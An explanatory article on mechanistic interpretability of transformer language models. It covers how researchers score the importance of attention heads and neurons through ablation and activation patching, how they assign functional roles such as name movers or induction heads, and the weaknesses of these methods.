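# Functional roles and importance of circuit nodes in language models

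## What are circuit nodes, importance scores and functional roles?

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next. Circuit analysis, a branch of interpretability research, tries to identify which components inside the network produce such a prediction and what each one computes. A component's importance score measures how much the model's output changes when a researcher removes or replaces that component. Its functional role is a description of what it computes, such as "copies a name from earlier in the sentence". Researchers can find that a component is important before they know what it does, and they have mostly measured importance across the whole model first, then studied the few components with large scores.

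### How components read and write

The models in question are transformers, which process text in a stack of layers. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, write the work of one layer as a sum:

$$h_i^l = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^l + f_i^l$$

The vector $h_i^l$ represents token $i$ after layer $l$. For that token, the layer's attention heads output $a_i^l$, and its MLP block (multi-layer perceptron, also called the feed-forward layer) outputs $f_i^l$. The running vector $h_i$, called the residual stream, starts as a learned embedding of the token, and each layer adds to it. After the last layer, the unembedding matrix converts the last token's vector into one score per vocabulary item, called a logit, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities.

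A component "reads" from the residual stream by multiplying the stream by a weight matrix, and "writes" to it by adding its result back in. Since writing is only addition, an early component's output stays in the stream for every later component to read unless something cancels it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) also showed that the attention heads in a layer, which textbooks usually present as one operation, are mathematically the same as separate heads whose outputs add up. This makes it reasonable to remove one head and see what changes.

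Attention heads carry information from one token position to another, and no other component does. Leaving aside scaling and normalisation, a head's output at position $i$ is

$$\sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j, \qquad A = \mathrm{softmax}(x^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, x)$$

where $x_j$ is the residual stream at position $j$ and $A_{ij}$ is the share of its attention that position $i$ gives to position $j$. The product $W_Q^\top W_K$ (the QK weights) decides where the head attends. The product $W_O W_V$ (the OV weights) decides what it writes from the token it attends to. An MLP neuron works at a single position. It takes a weighted sum of the stream there, passes that number through a non-linear function, and adds a fixed vector scaled by the result.

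A node is a component that the analyst treats as a unit: an attention head, a whole MLP block or a single neuron. A circuit is the subset of nodes and connections that produces the model's behaviour on a given task. In earlier work on image models, circuits connected features, which are human-interpretable properties in the activations. Rai and colleagues note that language model research later moved to components. This was convenient because a model's heads are easy to list, but a head does not necessarily do just one job.

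### Measuring importance

The simplest test is ablation, which removes a node's contribution and measures how much the model's performance suffers. Zero ablation sets the node's output to zero, but later components may depend on the node's usual average output, so this can disrupt the model for reasons unrelated to the task. Mean ablation replaces the output with its average over a set of inputs, and the result depends on which inputs are in the set. If they all contain names, the average still indicates that the node was carrying a name but no longer indicates which one.

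Activation patching gives finer control. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates it with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The researcher runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves a node's activation, then runs the model on the Colosseum prompt, substituting the saved activation, and records how the logits for "Rome" and "Paris" change. Replacing the Louvre prompt with the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro" would instead locate the nodes that register the language of the text. An importance score therefore depends on the contrast between the prompts, and a node that scores near zero on one contrast may matter a great deal for another.

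Researchers usually measure importance by the change in logit difference, which is the logit of the correct answer minus that of a chosen wrong one. For example, given the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a model might assign "Mary" a logit of 16.0 and "John" 12.5 (the numbers here are invented). The logit difference is 3.5, which makes "Mary" about 33 times as probable as "John". If patching one head with its activation from a prompt containing other names changes the logits to 15.2 and 13.2, the difference falls to 2.0, and the head's importance is 1.5 logits, or 43% of the original difference. If patching another head lowers both logits by 2, the difference stays at 3.5 and that head scores zero, although it may well have been raising the probability of names in general. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer this measure to probabilities because components add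 to logits directly. However, they warn that the difference can also rise just because a patch has lowered the wrong answer's logit, so they advise checking the two logits separately.

Patching every node is slow because it takes on the order of $nk$ runs of the model for $n$ prompts and $k$ nodes (*Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, 2025). Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once by multiplying the change in each node's activation by the gradient of the logit difference with respect to that activation. This takes only two forward passes and one backward pass, according to the review *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025). The estimate can be poor because it is a linear approximation to a nonlinear function. For connections between nodes, *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) reports a correlation with true patching effects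 of only $R^2 = 0.27$.

### Necessity and sufficiency

A node is necessary if removing it hurts performance on the task. A circuit is sufficient if it can do the task with every other node ablated. Patching can test for both properties. Noising, as Heimersheim and Nanda call it, means putting activations from a corrupted prompt into a clean run to see what breaks. Denoising means putting clean activations into a corrupted run to see what restores the answer.

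Noising and denoising can give different results for the same node. Suppose node C gives the right output only when nodes A and B are both right. Corrupting A alone breaks the output, so noising identifies A as important. Repairing A alone does not restore the output while B is still corrupted, so denoising does not identify A. If C needs only one of them, the results reverse. Repairing A alone restores the output, but corrupting A alone has no effect because B still supplies what C needs. Ablating nodes one at a time will then score both A and B as unimportant, even though ablating them together would destroy the behaviour.

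Denoising also shows a weaker kind of sufficiency than the kind that applies to a whole circuit. In a toy example from the same guide, an attention head carries "Nobel" forward to "Peace" and a neuron turns the combination into "Prize". Restoring the neuron alone restores the answer, but this doesn't show that the head is dispensable, because the neuron's clean activation already reflects the head's output. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) argues more broadly that researchers often describe a set of nodes as *the* mechanism when patching has shown only that changing those nodes shifts the output on average. Other routes through the network may be equally able to produce the behaviour.

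### The indirect object identification circuit

The standard worked example is *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, November 2022), which studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences like the one about Mary and John. The model has about 124 million parameters and 12 layers of 12 heads. The task is called indirect object identification (IOI). "John" is the subject (S), "Mary" is the indirect object (IO), and the right answer is the name that appears only once. Across 100,000 prompts generated from 15 templates, GPT-2 small gave the indirect object a higher logit than the subject 99.3% of the time, with a mean logit difference of 3.56.

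Their circuit contains 26 heads in seven classes. The table shows how the heads process the example sentence, from early layers to late ones. "9.6" means head 6 of layer 9, counting from zero.

| Class | Heads | On "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | At "went", attend to the "John" just before it and write information about "John" there |
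| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the second "John", attend to the first and write a signal that the name is a repeat and where the earlier copy stands |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | At the second "John", attend to "went", the token after the first "John", and write a similar signal |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | At the final "to", attend to the second "John" and write a signal that steers the name movers' attention away from "John" |
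| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | At the final "to", attend to "Mary" and raise the logit of "Mary" |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | At the final "to", attend to names and lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Add little in normal running; take over the job of the name movers if those are missing |

The induction heads depend on the previous token heads. Once the position of "went" holds information about "John", an induction head at the second "John" can find a match there.

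Wang and colleagues discovered all this by working backward from the output. Their main tool was path patching, a form of activation patching that changes what one head sends directly to a chosen receiver while holding the other heads at their original values. They replaced each head's direct contribution to the logits with its value from a sentence with three unrelated names. Patching heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 greatly reduced the logit difference, while patching 10.7 and 11.10 greatly increased it. They then looked at where the heads attended. The three helpful heads put an average attention of 0.59 on the indirect object, which suggested that they find the right name and copy it, so they were named for that role.

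To check the label "name mover", the team then passed name tokens through each head's OV weights to see whether the same name was among the five highest logits. It was more than 95% of the time for the name movers, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

The researchers then worked backwards to find heads that alter the name movers' queries, the vectors that determine what a head attends to, and found four with a marked effect. Patching all four together made the name movers attend more to the first "John" and less to "Mary", hence the name "S-inhibition". Further experiments showed that these heads write two signals, one about the identity of the repeated name and a stronger one about its position. When the researchers replaced the heads' outputs with ones in which both signals indicated the wrong name, the mean logit difference fell from 3.55 to −3.16, so the model favoured "John"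 about as strongly as it had favoured "Mary". Working back one more step, they found the duplicate token and induction heads, which they distinguished by their attention patterns.

The team knocked out all the name movers, expecting the model to fail, but the logit difference dropped by only 5%. A second round of path patching on the damaged model showed that other heads, called backup heads, were doing the copying.

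To test whether the 26 heads were sufficient, the researchers ablated everything else except the MLP blocks, which they left intact throughout. The circuit kept 87% of the full model's logit difference. In a harder test, they removed the same heads from both the circuit and the full model, which should then perform alike if the circuit were complete. When they searched for the sets of heads that produced the largest gap, the two differed by as much as 3.09 logits, so the account is incomplete.

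Toy models trained on a simplified version of the task suggest that it requires very little of this structure. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) found that a one-layer model with a single head gives each name in the prompt a probability of about one half, because it can copy names but cannot also tell which is correct. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) reports that two heads in one layer are enough for a perfect score. The task seems to require some division between detecting the right name and copying it, at least in models this small, but negative and backup name movers are features of GPT-2 small.

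### What the names leave open

People chose the seven names by looking at heads that had already scored as important, and several names make sense only inside IOI. The "S" in S-inhibition stands for the subject of an IOI sentence, and a name mover moves names because the prompts contain names. It is therefore an open question whether one fixed list of labels can cover heads in many tasks, and the more general names in the table do not settle it. A year earlier, Elhage and colleagues had described induction heads in small attention-only models as heads that find an earlier copy of the current token and copy whatever came after it. In IOI that would mean predicting "went". Wang and colleagues found that the induction heads' output served instead as a pointer to the first "John", and said that they had not worked out how this happened.

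Another problem is that roles are assigned by different criteria. Name movers have a copying score that anyone can recompute, whereas backup name movers are defined by a threshold. The team kept eight heads that belonged to no other class and had an effect above 2% after the knockout, and called the cut-off arbitrary. Four of the eight behave much like name movers. Two attend equally to both names and copy both, one prefers the first "John", and one attends to the second. The eight share a label because of their effect on the logit difference in a damaged model, even though they do visibly different things. Zheng, He and colleagues (2026), in *S^3martCirc*, object that such labels are subjective and tied to particular nodes and tasks, and propose learning importance and role together.

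It is also unclear whether a head keeps its role when the task changes. *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models* (2026) raises the possibility that a head shared between tasks responds to different facts in each and affects later components differently. Even within IOI, a head that steers attention away from the subject on most prompts can apparently help select it on others. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) finds that, on prompts that produce the wrong name, inputs omitted from the circuit change what the S-inhibition heads pass on. Feeding that altered signal to the name movers made the circuit choose the wrong name on 120 of 137 such prompts.

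Heads with the same functional role can have very different importance scores. Removing all four S-inhibition heads from the IOI circuit reduces the logit difference to 0.24. Restoring only head 8.10 raises it to 1.01, while restoring only head 7.3 raises it to 0.43. The name movers' scores are harder to relate to their role, because these heads write the answer, yet the model performs almost as well without them.

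## Can a head's role be measured from where it attends and what it writes?

Wang and colleagues chose their role names to suit a single task. To compare heads across tasks or models, researchers need numbers they can compute the same way for every head. They usually run the model on text built for the purpose, record each head's attention, and average the entries that should be large for a head with a given role. This requires no ablation, and one pass through the model covers every head. The average shows only where a head attends, so researchers test the head's OV weights separately to find out what it writes.

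### The standard scores

As before, $A_{ij}$ is the share of position $i$'s attention that goes to position $j$. In the table, $n$ is the number of positions in the average, and $p(i)$ is the earlier position that holds the same token as position $i$.

| Score | Formula | High for a head that |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i A_{i,\,i-1}$ | attends one step back |
| Prefix-matching (induction) | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i A_{i,\,p(i)+1}$ | finds an earlier copy of the current token and attends to whatever followed it |
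| First-token (attention sink) | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i A_{i,\,0}$ | puts its attention on the start of the text |
| Copying | $\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}\left[t_k \in \mathrm{top}_5(W_U W_O W_V x_k)\right]$ | raises the logit of the token it attends to |

Because a head's attention weights must sum to one, the head has to attend somewhere even when nothing in the text is relevant. Many heads then attend to the first token, and the attention sink score measures this.

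Researchers measure prefix matching on repeated sequences of random tokens, so that grammar and meaning don't influence which earlier tokens a head attends to. Suppose the text is a start marker followed by "cup red sky cup red sky". The table shows invented numbers for one head's attention from the second copy of each word.

| From | 0: start | 1: cup | 2: red | 3: sky | 4: cup | 5: red | 6: sky |
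|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4: cup | 0.20 | 0.10 | **0.55** | 0.05 | 0.10 | – | – |
| 5: red | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.10 | **0.50** | 0.05 | 0.05 | – |
| 6: sky | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | **0.45** | 0.05 | 0.05 |

At position 4, the earlier "cup" is at position 1 and the word after it is at position 2, so the relevant entry is 0.55. The entries for the next two rows are 0.50 and 0.45, which gives a prefix-matching score of (0.55 + 0.50 + 0.45) / 3 = 0.50. The first copy of each word has no earlier match, so it is left out of the average. Over the same three rows, the previous-token score is 0.05 and the first-token score is 0.25. Based on these scores, the head looks like an induction head.

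The attention matrix doesn't show what the head does with "red" after attending to it. For example, name movers and negative name movers both attend to names but have opposite effects on the logits, so you can't distinguish them by their attention scores.

The copying score, which Wang and colleagues applied to the name movers, measures only what a head writes directly to the output. In the formula, which leaves out normalisation, $t_k$ is one of the $m$ names, $x_k$ is the residual stream at that name and $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix. The calculation treats the head as if it attended to that name alone, so a high score doesn't mean that the head ever attends to names in practice. An S-inhibition head writes a signal for other heads to read, so there is no reason to expect it to score well. Other scores use the weights alone and need no prompt.

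### Turning scores into labels

Turning a score into a role label requires choosing a threshold. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) labeled all 1,088 attention heads in five Pythia models (70 million to 1.4 billion parameters) this way. Their main finding was that circuits with different connections can carry out the same computation, and they used the labels to describe which heads the circuits shared.

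Their task uses a longer version of the repeated sequence above. The model reads five random words, a target word, ten distractor words and then the first five words again, and it has to produce the target. They measured how much each head attends from the final position to the previous token, to the first token and to the earlier copy of the current token. They also measured the entropy of this attention, which is low when a head concentrates on a few tokens. Attention spread evenly over eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits.

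The labelling rule works as follows:

- A head gets the label "previous token", "sink" or "induction" if the matching statistic exceeds 0.20, 0.30 or 0.15 respectively. After division by its threshold, that statistic must also be at least 1.5 times the next highest.
- If no statistic dominates in this way and the entropy is 3 bits or more, the label is "diffuse".
- If no statistic dominates and the entropy is lower, the head gets the role with the highest score, provided that score passes its threshold. Otherwise it is also "diffuse".

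The percentages of heads with each label were:

| Model | Previous token | Induction | Sink | Diffuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 22.9 | 6.2 | 35.4 | 35.4 |
| Pythia-160M | 13.9 | 3.5 | 56.9 | 25.7 |
| Pythia-410M | 6.2 | 2.1 | 62.8 | 28.9 |
| Pythia-1B | 8.6 | 3.1 | 56.2 | 32.0 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 4.4 | 1.8 | 67.2 | 26.6 |

The paper's text gives the range for sinks as 35–63%, but its table lists 67.2% for the largest model. On either figure, most heads in the four larger models get a label that describes where they attend when they are not doing anything recognisable on this task. "Diffuse" is a leftover category, and the two labels that name a specific operation cover about 10% of all heads.

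The "induction" statistic here measures attention to the earlier copy of the current token, $A_{i,p(i)}$, whereas the prefix-matching score measures attention to the token after that copy. In the IOI circuit, attention to the earlier copy is the pattern of a duplicate token head, not an induction head. Makou and colleagues point out the difference and also ran the classification with attention to the token after the earlier copy, which they call the canonical pattern. The two versions gave the same label to 86.9% of heads.

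The high overall agreement doesn't show that the two definitions identify the same induction heads. The percentages in the table work out to about 27 heads with the induction label, while 100 heads show the canonical pattern. If those two groups had no head in common, about 127 labels would change and the two versions would still agree on 88% of heads. The reported figure is slightly lower, so the two definitions could be picking out entirely different heads. The canonical definition fits the behaviour better. When Makou and colleagues moved the target word to just before the five-word prefix, Pythia-160M never produced it. In 94.2% of cases, the model instead predicted the word that had followed the prefix.

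The label given to the invented head from the worked example depends on these choices. With the canonical statistic, it scores 0.50, more than three times the induction threshold, and is labeled an induction head. With the duplicate-token statistic, it scores only 0.08. None of its three statistics then passes its threshold, so the rule labels it "diffuse", although it puts about half its attention on a single token. If all three thresholds are halved, its first-token score of 0.25 passes, and the rule labels it a sink.

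Halving or doubling the thresholds changed between 7% and 35% of the real heads' labels. When the team repeated the classification on three fresh samples of words, 77–87% of heads kept their label. Because so many heads are sinks, two random labellings with the proportions in the table would still agree on about 47% of heads.

Conclusions about groups of heads held up better than individual labels. The team extracted circuits for five sets of inputs that differed in word frequency, and found that the heads shared by all five were less often sinks and more often previous-token heads. They rechecked this with five threshold settings in each of the five models. The shortage of sinks was significant in all 25 cases. The excess of previous-token heads appeared in all 25 and was significant in 20. Labels that are wrong for one head in five can still support a claim about hundreds of heads, but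 they are weak evidence about any particular head.

The rule also scores each head only at the final position. A previous-token head that supplies an induction head has its useful effect earlier in the text, at the target word, so scoring it at the final position assumes that it attends one step back everywhere. The labels are based only on attention and don't capture what a head writes. The team computed an OV copy score, the average contribution from one token's embedding to another token's logit over 200 random pairs, but did not use it to assign labels.

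### Comparing attention with the model's output

Another way to define a role is to check a head's attention against the words that the model actually produces. Patel, Trivedi and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models*, used an existing score of this kind to find retrieval heads, which copy facts out of a long text. They hid a sentence (the "needle") in unrelated Wikipedia text and asked a question that the model could answer only from that sentence. A head scores a point each time the token it attends to most is the needle token that the model has just produced:

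$$RS_h = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{M}\mathbf{1}\left[\text{head } h\text{'s most attended token at step } t \text{ is the output token}\right]$$

Here $N$ is the number of tokens in the needle and $M$ is the output length limit, set at 50. A head counts as a retrieval head if its average score over 600 examples is at least 0.01, which requires matching only about one needle token in a hundred. At this threshold, 203 of the 784 heads in Qwen2.5-7B and 183 of the 1,024 in Llama-3.1-8B qualified in at least one of five languages. Only 57.6% of those heads in Qwen and 45.9% in Llama qualified in all five.

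The team then kept the needle in one language, asked for the answer in another, and changed the definition slightly so that a head got credit for attending to the word that the model was translating. In Qwen2.5-7B, only 2 of the 15 highest-scoring heads for English were also among the top 15 ordinary retrieval heads. The new definition relies on another language model to match each output token to its source, and that model's matches had a precision of 0.67 against human annotation.

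Both scores picked out heads that the model needs. On MMLU-ProX, a multilingual multiple-choice benchmark, Llama-3.1-8B averaged 29.3% accuracy. Masking 25 random heads reduced this to 25.5%, masking the top 25 retrieval heads to 12.1%, and masking the top 25 translating heads to 8.6%.

### Assigning roles with a probe

Attention patterns are a natural way to define roles like "attends one step back", but it's hard to say what pattern a head for logical inference should have. *Cognitive Mirrors* (Ma, Wang et al., 2025) instead uses a classifier to find heads for eight functions taken from cognitive science: retrieval, knowledge recall, semantic understanding, syntactic understanding, mathematical calculation, logical reasoning, inference and decision-making.

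Their dataset, CogQA, contains 570 questions from existing reasoning benchmarks, which GPT-4o split into 3,402 subquestions with one function each. Human annotators checked the splits and the labels. One question is about the price of an $80 newspaper subscription after a 45% discount. Its subquestions include "What is the normal cost?", labeled retrieval, and "How much is the discount in dollars?", labeled mathematical calculation.

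The team gave each subquestion to the model along with the earlier subquestions and their answers. They recorded every head's output at up to five important tokens of the model's answer and averaged it. A small neural network, called a probe, then learned to predict the function from the outputs of all the heads together. It was right for 75–85% of test items across six Llama, Qwen and Yi models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. To divide the credit among heads, the researchers multiplied each head's input to the probe by the gradient of the probe's score for a function:

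$$I_j^{(c)} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial \hat{y}_c}{\partial \bar{x}_j}\cdot \bar{x}_j\right]$$

where $\bar{x}_j$ is the input from head $j$ and $\hat{y}_c$ is the probe's logit for function $c$. They ranked the heads by this score and kept those above the point where the curve flattens. In Llama-3.1-8B, this gave 59 of 1,024 heads for calculation, 118 for retrieval and 142 for logical reasoning.

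A probe of this kind shows that the heads' outputs contain information about the function, but not that any head performs it. The answer to the discount question is "36", so a head that only encodes that the current token is a number would help the probe recognise a calculation. The score $I_j^{(c)}$ measures a head's contribution to the probe's classification, which may differ from its contribution to the model's answer. If two heads carry the same information, the probe may rely on one and leave the other with a low score. The input for each head also includes the average output of its whole layer, so part of a head's score may come from other heads in that layer. A common control is to train the same probe on arbitrary labels and see how well it does, but Ma and colleagues don't report one.

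They did test the heads' effect on the model itself by masking them. The table gives the percentage of answers that stayed close to the model's original answers when they masked either the heads for one function or an equal number of random heads. This percentage does not directly measure whether the answers were correct.

| Model | Heads masked | Retrieval questions | Knowledge recall questions |
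|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Random | 84.7 | 83.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Retrieval | 8.2 | 33.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Recall | 75.3 | 38.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | Random | 75.3 | 53.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | Retrieval | 38.2 | 57.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | Recall | 71.2 | 30.3 |

In Qwen3-8B, each set of heads mainly affects its own kind of question, as expected from the labels. In Llama-3.1-8B, masking the retrieval heads disrupts recall slightly more than masking the recall heads does, but the order is reversed under COMET, a second measure of similarity. Perhaps the model cannot recall the right fact if it can no longer read the question properly, in which case the retrieval heads matter for recall without storing any knowledge.

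For most functions and models, masking the chosen heads did much more damage than masking random ones, but the results for calculation were weaker. In Llama-3.2-3B, masking the calculation heads did less damage than masking random heads, with 80.1% of answers surviving compared with 69.7%. Strengthening heads, by shifting their outputs towards the average for correctly answered questions, raised accuracy on 100 school maths problems by at most two points, and strengthening the semantic heads worked about as well as strengthening the calculation heads. The masking results are good evidence that the probe finds heads the model uses. The evidence that each set of heads performs the function it is named after is strongest for retrieval and much weaker for calculation.

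The results also depend on which answer tokens the researchers use to select heads. Masking the top 50 retrieval heads in Llama-3.1-8B left 89.4% of answers intact when they selected the heads using the first token of each answer, and 11.8% when they used all the tokens. Ma and colleagues also acknowledge that they assumed one function per subquestion and one per head, although a head may serve several.

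### Three roles for logical reasoning

*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) returns to attention patterns but designs the roles for one type of problem. A typical prompt reads "A is True, B is False, (A and B) is", and the model must answer true or false. The paper studies Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-14B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, using only prompts that the model answered correctly both in their original form and after a change that reversed the correct answer.

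They sorted heads into three roles. Splitting heads attend to the commas between clauses. Transmission heads attend within a clause and gather its content at the last token. Fact-retrieval heads attend from the expression or the query back to the words "True" and "False". The team first ablated heads one at a time and kept those whose loss did the most damage, overall and within each layer. For each of these, they measured the share of attention on facts ($f$), on boundaries ($b$) and within the clause ($i$), the entropy ($e$), the weight on the most attended token ($t$), and how stable the pattern was between two halves of the data ($s$). After standardising the six statistics, they computed three scores and gave each head the label with the highest:

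$$\begin{aligned}
\text{Fact retrieval} &= f - 0.20i - 0.15b + 0.20t - 0.10e + 0.08s\\
\text{Splitting} &= b - 0.15i - 0.10f + 0.15t - 0.08e + 0.10s\\
\text{Transmission} &= i - 0.20b - 0.10f + 0.18t - 0.08e + 0.12s
\end{aligned}$$

This avoids thresholds, but every head that enters the classifier gets one of the three labels, however poorly it fits. Standardising makes this worse because it scores each head relative to the others, with no minimum for any role. Some heads will almost always come out highest on each score, so finding all three roles in every model is weak evidence that the roles are real. It is more informative that the roles occur at different depths, since the formulas don't use layer position. In Qwen3-8B, splitting heads are mostly in early layers, transmission heads in the middle, and fact-retrieval heads from the middle onwards.

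The team ran everything twice, once with the facts first and once with the expression first. The counts below are for splitting, transmission and fact-retrieval heads, in that order.

| Model | Facts first | Expression first |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 66 / 129 / 175 | 116 / 114 / 167 |
| Qwen3-14B | 87 / 169 / 217 | 170 / 142 / 200 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 119 / 106 / 98 | 139 / 146 / 92 |
| Mistral-7B | 118 / 99 / 97 | 123 / 109 / 75 |

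In both Qwen models, the number of splitting heads nearly doubles when the expression comes first. Some change is unavoidable because a token can attend only to earlier tokens. An expression at the start of the prompt cannot attend to the facts after it, so a head that normally makes that connection has to show some other pattern. Similar totals would not show that each head kept its label, because heads could swap labels without changing the counts.

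To test these roles, Chen and colleagues ablated the top heads of each type and measured the change in the gap between the probabilities of the right and wrong answers. In Qwen3-14B with facts first, ablating 8 fact-retrieval heads reduced the gap by 0.24, 8 transmission heads by 0.34 and 8 splitting heads by 0.09. Ablating 8 random heads from outside the classified group increased it by 0.02. Chen and colleagues describe fact-retrieval heads as at least as important as transmission heads no matter how many are ablated, but in this model that is true only when 32 or more are ablated. The roles were harder to separate in the other model families. In Llama-3.1-8B, ablating any of the three types quickly reduced accuracy to the same low level, and in Mistral-7B even ablating random heads seriously harmed performance.

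The comparison with random heads is also a weak test of the role labels. The classified heads were in the group because ablating them did damage, and the random heads came from outside it, so ablating the classified heads would do more harm even if their labels were shuffled. Testing the labels would take an experiment in which the three roles predict different errors. For example, ablating fact-retrieval heads might make the model misread a truth value, while ablating splitting heads might make it confuse two clauses.

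## Can a role be read from the weights alone?

Scores based on a head's attention depend on the text researchers run through the model. The head's weights are the same for every prompt, so a label computed from them doesn't depend on the choice of task and can cover behaviour that no test prompt triggered.

### What a head would do to each token

The copying score for name movers passes names through a head's OV weights and the unembedding matrix. Doing the same with the embedding of every token in the vocabulary gives a single matrix:

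$$C = W_U\, W_O W_V\, W_E$$

Here $W_E$ is the embedding matrix. Column $s$ of $C$ lists how much the head would add to the logit of each vocabulary item if it attended only to token $s$ and the residual stream there held nothing but that token's embedding. In real text the head attends to several tokens, and its direct contribution to the logits at position $i$ is

$$\sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, C_{:,t_j}$$

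where $t_j$ is the token at position $j$. Attention only scales the columns and never changes what is in them, which is why Elhage and colleagues could study $C$ separately from the attention pattern.

The formula ignores normalisation and is exact only for heads in the first layer. For later heads, researchers often pass the embedding through the first MLP block before applying the OV weights, because these heads read the residual stream after that block has written to it.

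With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, $C$ has 2.5 billion entries, so we have to summarize it. Here are three invented heads for a vocabulary of "cup", "red" and "sky", in that order. Columns are for the attended token and rows are for the logits.

$$C_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0.5 & 0.5\\ 0.5 & 2 & 0.5\\ 0.5 & 0.5 & 2\end{pmatrix}\quad
C_2 = \begin{pmatrix} -2 & 0.5 & 0.5\\ 0.5 & -2 & 0.5\\ 0.5 & 0.5 & -2\end{pmatrix}\quad
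C_3 = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 3 & 0\\ -2 & -1 & 0\\ 0 & 0 & 3\end{pmatrix}$$

When the first head attends to "red", it adds 2 to the logit of "red" and 0.5 to the others, so it copies the token it attends to. The second head lowers "red" by 2 and raises the others, so it suppresses the token it attends to. Both roles can be read from the diagonal, which gives the effect of attending to a token on that token's own logit.

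Eigenvalues give a broader test, because they also detect heads that copy a property rather than an exact token. If $Cv = \lambda v$ and $\lambda$ is positive, attending to the mixture of tokens $v$ raises the logits of that same mixture, which might be all plural words. The eigenvalues are 3, 1.5 and 1.5 for the first head, and −1, −2.5 and −2.5 for the second. They always add up to the sum of the diagonal, here 6 and −6. A random matrix should have about as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones, but Elhage and colleagues found that the eigenvalues of 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer attention-only model were clearly skewed towards positive.

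They considered this strong evidence of copying, but not proof. The third head is a counterexample. Its eigenvalues, 1, 2 and 3, are all positive and also add up to 6, yet when it attends to "red", it lowers "red" by 1 and raises "cup" by 3.

### Suppressing and counting

*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy et al., 2023) applied this analysis to head 10.7 of GPT-2 small, one of the two negative name movers in the IOI circuit. For 84.7% of tokens in the vocabulary, the token's own logit was among the ten that the head would lower most when attending to it. In a web corpus, when the head attended strongly to a token, that token was among the ten most suppressed in 78.2% of cases.

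They also built a vocabulary matrix for the QK weights, setting the query to a token's unembedding vector, as if the model were about to predict that token. For 95.7% of tokens, the head's highest attention score went to the same token. The head therefore attends to an earlier copy of the word the model is about to predict and lowers that word's logit. After "All's fair in love and", earlier layers favour "love", and suppressing it leaves more probability for "war". This behaviour isn't specific to names, but it explains why the head looked like a name mover in reverse on IOI prompts.

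To measure how much of the head's behavior this explains, McDougall and colleagues removed everything from its output except the part that lowers the predictions for attended tokens, and kept that part only for the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly. What remained accounted for 76.9% of the head's direct effect on the model's predictions. This figure depends on the model's predictions for each text, so it does not come from the weights alone. The researchers also leave open exactly when the head acts and how strongly.

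Other roles show up off the diagonal. In *Successor Heads*, Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) looked for heads that turn "Monday" into "Tuesday" or "1" into "2", using eight kinds of ordered list, including numbers, days, months and letters. A head passes the test for "Monday" if, in its column for "Monday", the entry for "Tuesday" is higher than the entry for any other day. It counts as a successor head if it passes for more than half of all the tokens. They found such heads in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-2 models, from 31 million to 12 billion parameters. The test is fairly lenient because it compares "Tuesday" only with other days, so a head that raised an unrelated word even more would still pass.

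On ordinary text, the strongest successor head in Pythia-1.4B also did things that its score does not indicate. For example, it helped the model predict "MT" after "Microsoft Test Manager (". Succession accounted for 38.2% of the head's reduction in loss, and 28.7% fitted none of the four behaviours defined in the study.

### Scoring every head on a list of relations

MAPS, a method from Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, extends this approach to any role that can be written as pairs of tokens. For the relation "country to capital", the pairs $D_R$ include (Chile, Santiago) and (Bulgaria, Sofia). For each pair $(s,t)$, MAPS takes the head's column for $s$ and checks whether $t$ is among its $k$ highest entries. The head's score is the share of pairs that pass:

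$$\phi_R = \frac{1}{|D_R|}\sum_{(s,t)\in D_R}\mathbf{1}\left[t \in \mathrm{top}_k(C_{:,s})\right]$$

Using the lowest entries instead gives a score for suppressing the relation. For most relations, $k$ is 10, or 25 in Llama models, whose larger vocabulary has more variants of each word. For copying, $k$ is 1, or 3 in Llama. A head that scores at least 15% gets the label.

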